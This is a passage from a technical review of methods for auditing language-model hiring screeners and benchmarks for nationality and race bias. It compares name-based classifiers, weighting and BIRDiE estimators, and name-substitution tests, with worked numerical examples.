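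In a third calculation, the researchers isolated the effect of the mixing by replacing every voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, then regrouping the voters by inferred race. This removed all variation within each self-reported race, so the result didn't depend on which of its members the classifier misplaced.

| Extra monthly premium compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
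|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| **Hispanic** | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| **Asian** | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing alone would have shrunk the measured gap for Black drivers by about a third. But the classifier's errors were related to premiums, and this doubled the shrunken figure, leaving the estimate 29% too high. For Hispanic and Asian drivers, the same effect was too small to offset the mixing, so the measured gaps stayed below the true ones. Adjusting for age, gender and local economic conditions lowered both the true and measured gaps for Black drivers, but the measured gap was still 31% too high.

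The likely reason is that the classifier used ZIP codes, and premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and gender. The classifier tended to overcount whichever race was locally common. For every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, the classifier's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. (The paper's formula defines this error with the opposite sign, but its reported intercepts match the inferred count minus the true one.) Black voters in ZIP codes with few other Black voters tended to have lower premiums than Black voters elsewhere. The classifier labeled many of them White, which left ZIP codes with higher premiums overrepresented in its Black group.

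This is close to a worst case. An audit that used only names would not have had the ZIP code in both the proxy and the outcome, so its result might have been closer to the figure for mixing alone.

### Whether language models avoid errors tied to income

The standard method's errors vary with neighbourhood income. A language model might avoid this problem because it can classify a name without an address. In the first 2026 study of the question, Dasanaike replicated Argyle and Barber's finding that the standard method mislabels Black voters more often in richer areas. In North Carolina, its error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest. Gemini 3 Flash showed no statistically significant rise, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that its errors are unrelated to income.

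By October, Dasanaike had tested four states, and the link was smaller but still there. The table shows how much the odds of labeling a Black voter as White rise with each extra $10,000 of median income in the voter's ZIP code area:

| State | Standard method | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **South Carolina** | 30% | 15% |
| **Alabama** | 22% | 9% |
| **North Carolina** | 18% | 7% |
| **Florida** | 9% | 11% |

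Gemini roughly halved the link in three states but not in Florida. It brought no consistent improvement for Hispanic voters, which is more worrying for name audits. The standard method's errors for Black voters come largely from its reliance on geography, which a better classifier can reduce. Among Hispanic voters, the names themselves correlate with neighbourhood income, so any classifier that works from names will tend to make the same errors.

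*Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) also suggests that part of the problem can be fixed. It studied voters whose surnames are missing from the census tables. The standard method falls back on the same generic probabilities for all of these surnames. Replacing those probabilities with predictions from the name itself substantially weakened the link between errors and income.

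Better labels led to better estimates. Across twelve racial gaps in turnout and neighbourhood income in Florida and North Carolina, the average error was 5.6 points with the standard method and 2.1 with Gemini. For gaps in Democratic registration, the average error fell from 22.7 points to 10.8, which is still large. In Florida, the true registration gap between Black and White voters was 53.1 points, but Gemini's labels gave 38.9.

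A language model can add further error by declining to label some names. White voters in Pipal and colleagues' sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5's labels gave a difference of 10.3 years. Leaving some voters unlabeled accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years, so even perfect labels for the remaining voters would have overstated the gap.

### What carries over to nationality

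All of these measured gaps concern race in the United States. None of the studies compares a gap between assigned nationalities with the gap between true ones. Chen and colleagues' formulas apply to any two groups, but the size and direction of the errors found for race can't be assumed to hold for nationality. The mortgage and insurance results depend on addresses, which most nationality classifiers don't use. The mechanism behind those results matters in a name audit only to the extent that names correlate with place or income.

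Weighted estimates can be biased when the audited system has information about nationality that the name classifier lacks. A name classifier assigns the same probabilities to an Andrey Ivanov from Ukraine and an Andrey Ivanov from Russia. A model that ranks job applications also has their universities, languages and past employers, and may rank the two very differently. The weighted estimator would then understate the gap between Russians and Ukrainians.

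The effect of marriage probably carries over most directly, and Dasanaike expects it to affect national origin inferred from names. The marriage study gives a formula for the error that married surnames cause in a weighted average for the women of one group:

bias = m(1 − m)(a_o − a_m)·δ / (m·a_m + (1 − m)·a_o)

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband from another group. The average probability that the classifier gives to the correct group is a_m for these women and a_o for the rest. The last term, δ, is the average outcome for the rest minus the average outcome for these women. The formula leaves out women from other groups whom the classifier counts towards this one.

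Suppose 30% of a German company's female Ukrainian applicants have a German husband's surname. The classifier gives these women an average probability of 10% of being Ukrainian, and the others 70%. If the company's model shortlists 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, the true shortlisting rate for Ukrainian women is 36%, but the weighted estimate is about 31%. If only 5% of the women were in the first group, the error would be less than one percentage point.

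Small communities may be affected most, because people with few compatriots nearby are more likely to marry outside the group. In the United States, Dasanaike's formula predicts that married surnames inflate the estimated Democratic share of Asian women by 0.9 points in California and 0.7 in New York, but by 3.0 to 4.1 points in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia.

The error also depends on each country's naming customs. Lebanese women keep their own surname when they marry, but the state moves their voter registration to their husband's home locality. For women registered under another sect, predictions from the surname alone were right 52.0% of the time, and adding the locality lowered the accuracy to 29.4%. A classifier that uses only names would therefore tend to recognise a Lebanese woman with a foreign husband more easily than a woman from a country where wives take their husband's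 name. An audit comparing the two nationalities could report a gap partly caused by this difference in customs.

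## When the audited model reads the name itself

Marriage, class and religion link names to outcomes indirectly, through people's lives, but a language model that screens job applications can link names to outcomes directly, because its input usually includes the applicant's name. If the model marks down names that look Belarusian, it will mostly reject the Belarusians whom the auditor's classifier labels correctly, not those it labels as Russian. The classifier's errors are then related to the outcome because the model and the classifier both respond to the name, regardless of the applicants' incomes or marriages.

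### Two paths from nationality to the output

Nationality can affect what the model does in two ways:

- Nationality influences a person's name, and the name changes the output.
- Nationality influences the rest of the application, such as schools, employers, languages and writing style, and that content changes the output.

The audited model could infer Andrey Kim's national origin from his Korean surname and Russian first name, or from other details in his application, which might include a degree from Tashkent and a previous job in Moscow. Removing his name leaves those other details in place. A name classifier has the opposite limitation, because it uses only the name.

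On the second path, the model can mark Kim down without working out where he comes from. It might do so because it infers from his degree that he is foreign, or because the job needs experience with German clients. *PopResume* (2026), a study of résumé screeners, separates effects that run through qualifications from those that run through proxies such as names and addresses, and treats the proxy effects as unlawful under Title VII. In some of its tests, opposing direct and indirect effects left a total gap close to zero. These effects are harder to separate for nationality, because a degree from Tashkent is both a qualification and a clue to where its holder grew up.

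The clearest experiment on the two paths concerns gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate salaries from résumés with identical work histories. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. They then took 300 résumés and varied the name, honorific and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". The descriptive words changed the estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned role. The name, honorific and pronouns did so in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor who looked only at names would have missed a large part of the effect, though the split would probably differ on ordinary résumés because the researchers had chosen stereotypical descriptions.

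Models can often follow the second path for ethnic background without any name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on résumés for jobs in Singapore that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, with macro-F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997. Languages alone were enough. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.972 to 0.130 when the researchers removed languages, but they had already removed the other clues, so the test doesn't show whether those would have been enough without languages.

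In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) listed English as the only language on all 620 résumés. Nine models still recovered the intended background from descriptions of community work and interests 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the text was explicit, but with the faintest clues, the recovery rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

A model that can infer someone's background may not act on it. Chen and Xiao estimated that any common effect on screening scores was below 0.13 points out of 100, whereas Tan and colleagues found that models favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The two studies used different models, cues and job markets, so neither result reliably predicts how another screening tool will behave.

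When an applicant has a language model write a résumé, the applicant's name may also influence the wording. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) audited models for this effect by having them write German résumés from job profiles under varied names, then removing the names and training a simple classifier to recover ethnicity from the remaining text.

### Six hundred recognisable names

An invented company has 1,000 applicants from country X and 1,000 from a comparison group. Of the nationals of X, 600 have names that are found only in X. The other 400 have names that are just as common in the comparison group. Inoshita notes that immigration and international marriage make such cases increasingly frequent. The company's language model responds to the name and to nothing else that is related to nationality:

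| | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X, recognisable name** | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| **X, other name** | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| **Comparison group** | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The model accepts 480 of the 1,000 nationals of X, or 48%, so the true gap is 12 points.

An auditor who assigns each person one nationality puts the 600 people with recognisable names in X and the other 1,400 in the comparison group. The acceptance rates are 40% and 60%, so the auditor reports a gap of 20 points. The classifier put no one in X wrongly, so the whole error comes from the 400 nationals it missed, whom the audited model treated better than the 600 with recognisable names.

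Random misassignment would have had the opposite effect. Precision is 100% for X and 71.4% (1,000 of 1,400) for the comparison group, so the shrinkage factor is 0.714 and the auditor would have measured 8.6 points. The shrinkage result of Chasalow and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes names are unrelated to outcomes within each group.

The 20-point figure measures how much the model penalises a recognisable name. The EEOC counts discrimination based on perceived national origin, so a lawyer might care more about this penalty than about the average for all nationals of X. But the auditor is wrong to report it as the gap between the two nationalities.

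### Why weighting gives exactly 12 points

For the weighted estimator, the probability of being from X is 1 for people with recognisable names and 400/1,400, or 2/7, for the other 1,400. The weighted acceptance rates are

X: (600 × 1 × 0.40 + 1,400 × 2/7 × 0.60) / (600 + 400) = 480/1,000 = 48%

Comparison: (1,400 × 5/7 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 600/1,000 = 60%

The gap is 12 points, even though the auditor still doesn't know which of the 1,400 people are the 400 nationals of X. The model accepts all 1,400 at the same rate, so weighting each person's outcome by two sevenths gives the same average as picking out the right 400.

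Corollary 3.2 of Chen and colleagues states the general rule. If

Y ⊥ A | Z,

the weighted estimate approaches the true gap as the sample grows. The symbol ⊥ means "is unrelated to", so the condition is that the outcome Y is unrelated to nationality A among people with the same name Z. The covariance in their error formula is then zero for every name. Chen and colleagues call the condition "trivially satisfied" when an algorithm makes the decision and the proxy includes all of the algorithm's inputs. Language models often choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't break the condition, because the randomness has nothing to do with nationality.

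The result also holds only if the probabilities are correct for this group of applicants. A classifier trained on a different mix of countries might give each of the 1,400 people a 10% chance of being from X instead of 29%. The weighted gap would then be 16.2 points. If the classifier gave them a 0% chance, the gap would be 20 points, the same as with hard labels.

### When the rest of the résumé carries nationality

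A real screening model usually has the whole résumé. Some of the 400 nationals of X with ordinary names will have degrees from X, or employers there, and the model may accept them less often than their namesakes. An auditor who has only names and decisions can't detect this. In every row below, the model accepts 40% of the people with recognisable names and 60% of the other 1,400:

| Acceptance rate, 400 nationals of X with other names | Acceptance rate, comparison group | True gap |
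|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 12 points |
| 50% | 64% | 20 points |
| 40% | 68% | 28 points |

The auditor's data are identical in all three cases, so the weighted estimate is always 12 and the hard-label estimate is always 20. The weighted estimate is correct in the first row, where only the name matters. In the second row, it understates the gap by 8 points, and the hard-label estimate happens to be correct.

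An auditor could in principle repair the weighted estimator by giving the classifier everything the audited model had. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* gives the example of a manager who reviews applications on paper, where weighting works as long as the analyst observes everything the manager used and includes it in the probabilities. For a language model, the auditor would need the probability of each nationality given the entire résumé. Learning those probabilities takes a large set of résumés from people whose nationality is known, which few auditors have.

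The condition is also more plausible for the model's own score or recommendation than for the final hiring decision. If a recruiter interviews the applicants whom the model recommends, the final decision depends on accents, conversation and other things that are not in any file.

### The opposite assumption

The same paper introduces BIRDiE, a method that estimates gaps from the same kind of probabilities (a correction for cases where weighting fails) but reverses the assumption. It requires

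Y ⊥ S | R, G, X,

where S is the surname, R the person's true group, G their location and X any other recorded characteristics. (This X is unrelated to the country in the example.) Applied to nationality, weighting assumes that among people called Ivanov, Russians and Ukrainians do equally well. BIRDiE assumes that among Ukrainians in the same place with the same recorded characteristics, people called Ivanov do as well as people called Shevchenko. Weighting therefore allows nationality to affect the outcome only through the information in the proxy. BIRDiE allows almost any other route but forbids the name to have an effect of its own.

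In its simplest form, BIRDiE's calculation treats the acceptance rate for each name as a mixture of the groups' acceptance rates, and solves for the latter. In the example there are two equations:

Recognisable names: 40% = μ_X

Other names: 60% = 2/7 · μ_X + 5/7 · μ_C

Here μ_X and μ_C are the average acceptance rates for country X and the comparison group. The solution is μ_X = 40% and μ_C = 68%, a gap of 28 points. That gap is correct in the third row of the table, where nationals of X have the same low acceptance rate whatever their names. In the first row, 28 points is more than twice the true gap. The calculation gives all nationals of X the 40% rate that the model applied only to recognisable names, and the totals then add up only if the comparison group's rate is 68%.

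BIRDiE's developers acknowledge that name-based discrimination violates its assumption, but argue that it is otherwise usually the more credible of the two assumptions. Chasalow and colleagues agree. In party registration, for example, nobody assigns voters to parties by reading their surnames, and people who share a surname but differ in race often vote differently. When the well-calibrated probabilities from Dasanaike's small classifier were used as weights, estimates of gaps in Democratic registration were off by 24.5 points on average. Applying BIRDiE to probabilities from names reduced the average error to 4.2 points.

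Dasanaike's data also contain the reverse failure. Black voters in Florida were 28.6 points less likely than White voters to live in a higher-income area, but BIRDiE again exaggerated the gap, estimating it at 40 points. Dasanaike had used each voter's location to help estimate race but left it out of the outcome model. Location directly determines whether someone lives in a higher-income area, so it broke the assumption much as a name does when a hiring model reacts to it.

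An auditor can't check the two estimates by seeing whether they match. The BIRDiE paper proves that, within one location, weighting and the simple form of BIRDiE always give different estimates unless names identify everyone perfectly or the weighted estimate shows no gap. The true gap can also lie outside the range between them. If the 400 nationals of X with ordinary names had unusually strong résumés and the model accepted 70% of them, the true gap would be 4 points, below both estimates.

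Sorting surnames into broad types, as the BIRDiE researchers did, can help when a type stands for an ethnic subgroup. It helps less when the model reacts to how foreign a name looks, because the method needs the probability of nationality to vary between names of the same type. In the example, everyone with a recognisable name is a national of X, and every name in the other type has the same probability of 2/7, so the probability doesn't vary within either type.

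Neither assumption can be tested from names and outcomes alone. But unlike someone studying voters, an auditor with access to the language model can rerun the decisions with the names removed. This would eliminate the difference between recognisable and other names in the first row of the table and change nothing in the third. A partial change would mean that both paths matter and that neither estimator is reliable on its own. BIRDiE's assumption is also more plausible for decisions made without names, as it would be for a manager who reviews applications with the names hidden.

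### When one model labels the names and makes the decisions

Language models are among the most accurate name classifiers, so an auditor may use the audited model, or a closely related one, to label applicants by nationality. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) uses a simple prompt that gives a name and asks for the likely nationality and ethnic background. The researchers then checked whether the answers were reasonable for the names, but such a check can't catch a reasonable guess that is wrong about the person.

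If the labeling model is also the audited model, its label records what the model takes the name to mean. Its mistakes then coincide with the cases in which the screening system misjudges someone's origin. The recognisable-name example can show how much this matters. Suppose the audited model again recognises 600 of the 1,000 nationals of X and accepts 40% of them, and 60% of everyone else. The auditor's classifier also finds 600 nationals and never mislabels anyone from the comparison group, but they may not be the same 600:

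| Nationals of X recognised by both | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| 360 (the overlap expected by chance) | 8.6 points |
| 480 | 14.3 points |
| 600 (identical errors) | 20 points |

The true gap is 12 points throughout, and the classifier's recall and precision never change. The auditor therefore can't tell from the classifier's accuracy whether the measured gap is too small or too large. That depends on how much the classifier's errors overlap with the audited model's.

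Switching to another company's model may not reduce the overlap much. Dasanaike had three language models classify voters by race. In Florida, pairs of models gave the same answer for 86.4% of voters on average, although the models classified only 75.2% correctly. Two models can't both be right more often than the weaker one is, so a typical pair must have given the same wrong label to at least 11% of voters, which is at least 45% of a typical model's errors.

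Studies of other tasks have also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, which may lead a model acting as a judge to overrate other models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the strongest models had to choose between two candidates. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When models could abstain, their errors coincided less often than chance would predict. Letting a labeling model answer "cannot tell" might therefore make its errors more independent, but it would leave some applicants out of the audit.

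Some of the overlap comes from the names themselves. A language model, a classifier trained on email contacts and a human recruiter would all classify a Belarusian with a Russian name as Russian. No labeling method that relies on the name can tell that person from a Russian, so using an unrelated classifier removes only the mistakes specific to one model or family of models.

Using the audited model's own labels can still be sensible if the auditor wants to know how the model treats people it perceives as coming from a given country. The auditor then has to match the conditions of the real decision. A model given only "Andrey Kim" may answer "South Korea", but the same model may infer Uzbekistan when it also sees the Tashkent degree. It may also infer no nationality at all. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a full résumé, the models named the intended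 group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for White ones, for which they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. The natural comparison group in such an audit may be people for whom the model infers no origin, which will include some nationals of every country in the study.

The choice of labels also determines which groups' treatment the auditor can observe. If a company screened applicants with GPT-4.1-mini and the model marked down names it associated with India, Kenyans with names like Santokh Singh Matharu would be marked down too. An auditor using the model's labels would count any resulting rejections as evidence of bias against Indians and overlook the harm to Kenyans.

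## Choosing names to stand for countries in tests of language models

A name-substitution test involves no real applicants, so the auditor can't get anyone's nationality wrong. But comparing a model's responses to "Aliaksandr" and "Thomas" shows how it treats Belarusians only if it associates "Aliaksandr" with Belarus, rather than with Russia or no country at all.

### How a weak signal distorts the result

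Suppose a model shortlists applicants 10 percentage points less often when it takes them for Belarusians. The auditor tries ten Belarusian names. The model reads six as Belarusian and treats the other four like any ordinary name, so the average drop is only 6 points. In general, let τ be the effect of a name that the model reads as intended. If a share p of the names have that effect and the rest have none, then

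measured effect = p·τ + (1 − p)·0 = p·τ

This distorts a comparison of two countries unless p is similar for both. Suppose the model marks down Koreans and Swedes by the same 10 points, but recognizes 90% of the Korean names as Korean and only 30% of the Swedish names as Swedish. The auditor measures drops of 9 and 3 points and reports a 6-point bias against Koreans relative to Swedes that doesn't exist.

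The remaining names may instead signal another country. If the model reads them as country B, the measured effect for country A is

p·τ_A + (1 − p)·τ_B

With six of the ten Belarusian names read as Belarusian and four as Russian, and a true effect of −10 points for Belarus, the result depends on how the model treats Russians:

| Effect of being read as Russian | Measured effect of the "Belarusian" names |
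|---|---|
| 0 | −6 points |
| −10 points | −10 points |
| −20 points | −14 points |
| +20 points | +2 points |

If the auditor compares the Belarusian list directly with a Russian one, and the model confuses only these two countries, the measured gap is (p_A + p_B − 1)(τ_A − τ_B), where p is the share of each list that the model assigns to the correct country. The factor p_A + p_B − 1 has the same form as the shrinkage factor for a records audit, but p here corresponds to recall instead of precision, so the mix of countries among a company's applicants doesn't affect it.

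Whether p·τ is an error depends on what the audit is meant to measure. If the ten names are a fair sample of Belarusians' names, a 6-point drop correctly describes how the model treats the average Belarusian on the basis of a name, but it understates the drop for people the model believes to be Belarusian.

### A benchmark with nationalities replaced by names

Pelosio and colleagues adapted their stereotype questions from BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering). The 25 nationality templates cover topics such as poverty, terrorism, drunkenness and fraud, and each involves people of two nationalities. In the ambiguous version, the only right answer is "Unknown". The other version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear.

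For each of the 68 nationalities, the researchers took ten first names, mainly from public sources such as censuses, Wikipedia and the genealogy site Forebears. They drew names three times for each of 3,080 questions, for 9,240 in total. They then ran six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have since replaced all six.

The bias score starts from the answers other than "Unknown":

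s = (2 × answers that match the stereotype − all such answers) / all such answers

The value s is 1 if every guess matches the stereotype and 0 if the guesses split evenly. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is s multiplied by the model's error rate. When nationalities were stated, Claude 3 Haiku wrongly guessed on 61.9% of ambiguous questions and had an s of 0.469, so its bias score was 0.619 × 0.469 = 0.290.

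Pelosio and colleagues also introduce an error retention ratio, which is the error rate with names divided by the error rate with stated nationalities. A ratio of 1 means that the substitution made no difference to the number of errors. These are the results for ambiguous questions, with a last column that divides the bias scores in the same way:

| Model | Errors, nationality | Errors, name | Error retention ratio | Bias, nationality | Bias, name | Bias retained |
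|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.68 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 14.3% | 0.76 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 14% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.8% | 11.6% | 0.65 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.9% | 59.4% | 0.96 | 0.290 | 0.091 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 6.4% | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 14.8% | 0.92 | 0.057 | 0.027 | 47% |

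The error retention ratio is a poor measure of how much stereotyping remains, because it also counts wrong guesses that go against the stereotype. Claude 3 Haiku still guessed almost as often and retained 96% of its errors, but its bias score fell by more than two thirds. The share of its guesses that matched the stereotype fell from 73% to 58%, where 50% would mean no pattern. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 84% to 58%.

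### Less bias or a weaker signal

Pelosio and colleagues did not test which countries the models associated with the names, so the lower bias scores could mean either less stereotyping or a weaker signal of nationality.

If the weak signal were the whole explanation, the formula p·τ implies that GPT-4o picked up a nationality from only about 17% of the names. That seems low for a model that gets nationality right for three quarters of people on Wikipedia, but those tests used full names. The 68 nationalities include nine from Spanish-speaking countries, seven from Arab ones and five from English-speaking ones, and a first name rarely distinguishes countries within those groups. The British list includes Noah and Oliver, which are common well beyond Britain. Confusing neighbouring countries may not matter much, however, since a stereotype about terrorism probably affects how the model treats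 "Hussein" whether it links the name to Iraq or Syria.

A model may also be able to identify a name when asked but not use it otherwise. The best evidence comes from *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, in which Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The requests signaled the user's race and gender through a first name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. The researchers then asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as an option. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a first name, depending on which published list the name came from. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range for names was 4.7% to 11.2%. These figures are for race in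 the United States, but they make a value of 17% for nationality seem more plausible.

The same study suggests how to separate the two explanations. The auditor asks the audited model where each person comes from, using the test's own wording and allowing "can't tell", and then checks the bias score for the names whose nationality the model identified. If that score is about as high as with stated nationalities, the names were a weak signal of nationality. If it is still much lower, the model stereotypes less when given a name. Tonneau and colleagues compared the race a model inferred with the race the cue was meant to convey. Wherever inferred race had a significant effect, that effect was larger than the effect of intended race. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the difference was $1,239 by inferred race and $238 by intended race.

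The check has two weaknesses. Names that a model identifies easily are the most distinctive, and they may also have the strongest associations with class or religion. A cue can also change a model's output without the model inferring anything about the person. For example, OLMo 2 never identified a Black user from African American dialect, but its answers shifted more with dialect than those of the other two models.

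Replacing a nationality with a name can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. In Pelosio and colleagues' test, when the text contained the answer, GPT-4o's bias score was close to zero with both nationalities and names, but its error rate fell from 3.6% with nationalities to 0.6% with names. Perhaps a nationality such as "Iraqi" makes the model reluctant to single anyone out. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, adding a typically Black name shifted the answers in nearly the same way as adding a typically White one (a correlation of about 0.99). Auditors should therefore compare names with each other, because comparing a name with no name mostly measures the effect of having a name in the prompt.

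Signaling identity with cues other than names often leads to different conclusions. Tonneau and colleagues found that in eight of the nine combinations of task and model they tested, at least two cues gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six cues across seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. The cues' effects were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue can still change a study's findings on bias.

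### Names that signal some countries better than others

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) indirectly measured what models infer from a user's name. They used Facebook data to find the 30 most popular first names in each of 30 countries. They told a model "My name is" followed by one of these names, then asked it about food, clothing and traditions. Another language model judged whether the top suggestion belonged to the name's country, and agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers subtracted how often the model favoured that country when given no name.

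The effect was strongest for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, at roughly 20 to 35 percentage points. For Swedish, Swiss and Canadian names, some models suggested things from the name's country less often than when given no name. A test that used these lists to compare Koreans with Swedes would therefore have the same problem as the invented example, because p would differ between the two groups.

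Names that several countries share pulled the answers in several directions:

| Name | Share of answers leaning towards each country |
|---|---|
| **Juan** | Mexico 13.9%, United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| **Ali** | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| **Jun** | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |
| **Isabelle** | France 5.1%, Switzerland 1.1% |

An auditor who used "Juan" to stand for Peru would mostly be testing how a model treats Mexico and the United States, because models fall back on whichever culture dominates their training data. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening. Popular names are particularly prone to it because they tend to be used in several countries. But the researchers had good reason to choose them, since models handle rare names less reliably.

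### Two ways to build a list of names

In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models act as venture capitalists and decide how much to invest in a startup. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university vary. The six origin groups are White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma, most of which are ethnic groups rather than nationalities. Each group has three female and three male names, for a total of 36. Facchini generated the names with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, so that they would reflect the associations found in language models. Neither human raters nor a classifier checked how people or models perceive the names.

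GPT-4o's list has some problems. The French founders' surnames are Martin, Bernard and Thomas, which also occur in English-speaking countries, so the founders' nationality must be inferred mostly from their first names. Two of the three Kurdish surnames, Barzani and Talabani, belong to the two most powerful political families in Iraqi Kurdistan. The design treats Kurds as a disadvantaged group in Iran, but a model could associate these names with Iraq and with an elite. Roma founders have surnames such as Stanescu, which a model may well classify as Romanian.

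Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, used much longer lists. For each of nine ethnic groups, including Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Russian and Thai, they combined 100 first names with 50 surnames, giving 5,000 full names per group and 45,000 in total. The names came from population databases and the rosters of international academic and music competitions. Native speakers checked each name's origin and gender, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones. They asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to predict each person's score in a mathematics competition and to rate their authenticity. They did this under five combinations of language and script, which produced 900,000 responses.

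Their native speakers could confirm that a name is Thai, but not that people outside Thailand, or the audited model, would recognise it as Thai. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of race and gender bias in AI agents, checked its 30 names with a human panel and with four models from three companies. The models identified the intended race every time. The human panel was still useful, because a model's answers about what a name connotes may reflect the same associations that the test is meant to measure. This concern is stronger for names that a language model wrote.

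Population statistics are a third source. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, asked every audited model to infer the gender and ethnicity of each name, and all the models' answers matched the ones the study intended. It treats this only as proof that the models recognized what the names were meant to signal, and relies on published frequency data to establish that real people in each group have such names. A name chosen to signal nationality could easily pass one check and fail the other. "Juan" is common in Peru, but Pawar and colleagues' results suggest that few models would associate it with Peru first.

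*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* argues that researchers should decide whether they are studying names or people. It accepts studies of what models associate with names, but calls experiments on imaginary people only "marginally acceptable", because they reinforce the idea that names reveal identity.

### What else a name signals

A name that signals the right country still signals other things, and the auditor can't vary the country while holding all of them fixed.

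*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) had six models choose between pairs of American first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, more typically White and less typically male. Gender mattered most, then age, popularity and race. If an auditor's Polish names are typical of grandparents and the German names are typical of teenagers, age may explain part of the gap between them.

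Balancing the lists by gender helps only if the model infers the correct gender from each name. Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany, and many Chinese names lose any sign of gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Facchini's pronouns solve this problem.

Names can suggest class as well as country. In Germany, for example, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Comparing a list of aristocratic French names with a list of German names like Kevin would measure class as much as country. All four models in *AgentFairBench* recognised the intended races perfectly, but none rated a White-coded name as lower in status, so names that clearly signal race can also differ in the class they suggest. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge that competition delegates often come from wealthier families, and expect this to affect all nine groups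 about equally. An equal effect is doubtful for mathematics scores in particular, because if one group's names came mostly from academic rosters and another's from population databases, a model might link the first group's names to mathematics for reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

If a model marks down "Hussein", it may be reacting to Islam rather than to Iraq. An auditor can test this by adding typically Muslim names from Indonesia, Senegal and Türkiye, and typically Christian names from Iraq. If the model penalized all the Muslim names by a similar amount and didn't penalize the Iraqi Christian names, that would suggest it was reacting to religion.

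A Chinese surname suggests a family history of migration more strongly when the first name is Western than when it is Chinese. In *Name of Thrones*, an earlier study by Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, Western first names raised the status that models gave to East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls. A test that uses only traditional full names may therefore overstate the penalty for emigrants' children.

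Like NameBERT, large language models split rare names into more tokens (fragments) than common ones. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that this difference affects how models handle names, by an amount that varies between model families. A model can therefore handle two lists of names differently because one contains rarer names, even if the lists match on gender and ethnicity. The problem is probably worse for nationality than for race in the United States, because names from small countries are rare in mostly English training text.

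Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo found that GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the groups in mathematics depended on the script used for the names. Rankings from different prompt languages agreed closely when the names were in the Latin alphabet (average correlation 0.94). When the researchers wrote all the names in Chinese or Thai script, the average correlation with the Latin rankings fell to 0.66. With a Thai prompt, Chinese names ranked first in the Latin alphabet and sixth in Thai script. DeepSeek-V3's mathematics rankings hardly changed, and every correlation was at least 0.90.

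The authors conclude that script activates a different set of biases in GPT-4o-mini. But their native speakers could check only the names, not how the model read them. The model may find a Russian or Iranian name harder to recognise in Thai letters, which could explain part of the change. Either way, a test with romanised names may not show a company how its system behaves when it screens Thai applicants in Thai.

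### Why more names help more than more calls

Calling a model 1,000 times with the name "Jean Martin" yields a precise estimate of how the model treats Jean Martin. It reveals much less about how the model treats French names, because the next French name may get a different response. If an auditor uses K names for a country and makes R calls with each, the variance of the country's average is

σ²_name / K + σ²_call / (K·R)

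The first term reflects differences between names from the same country and the second reflects randomness between calls. Extra calls reduce only the second.

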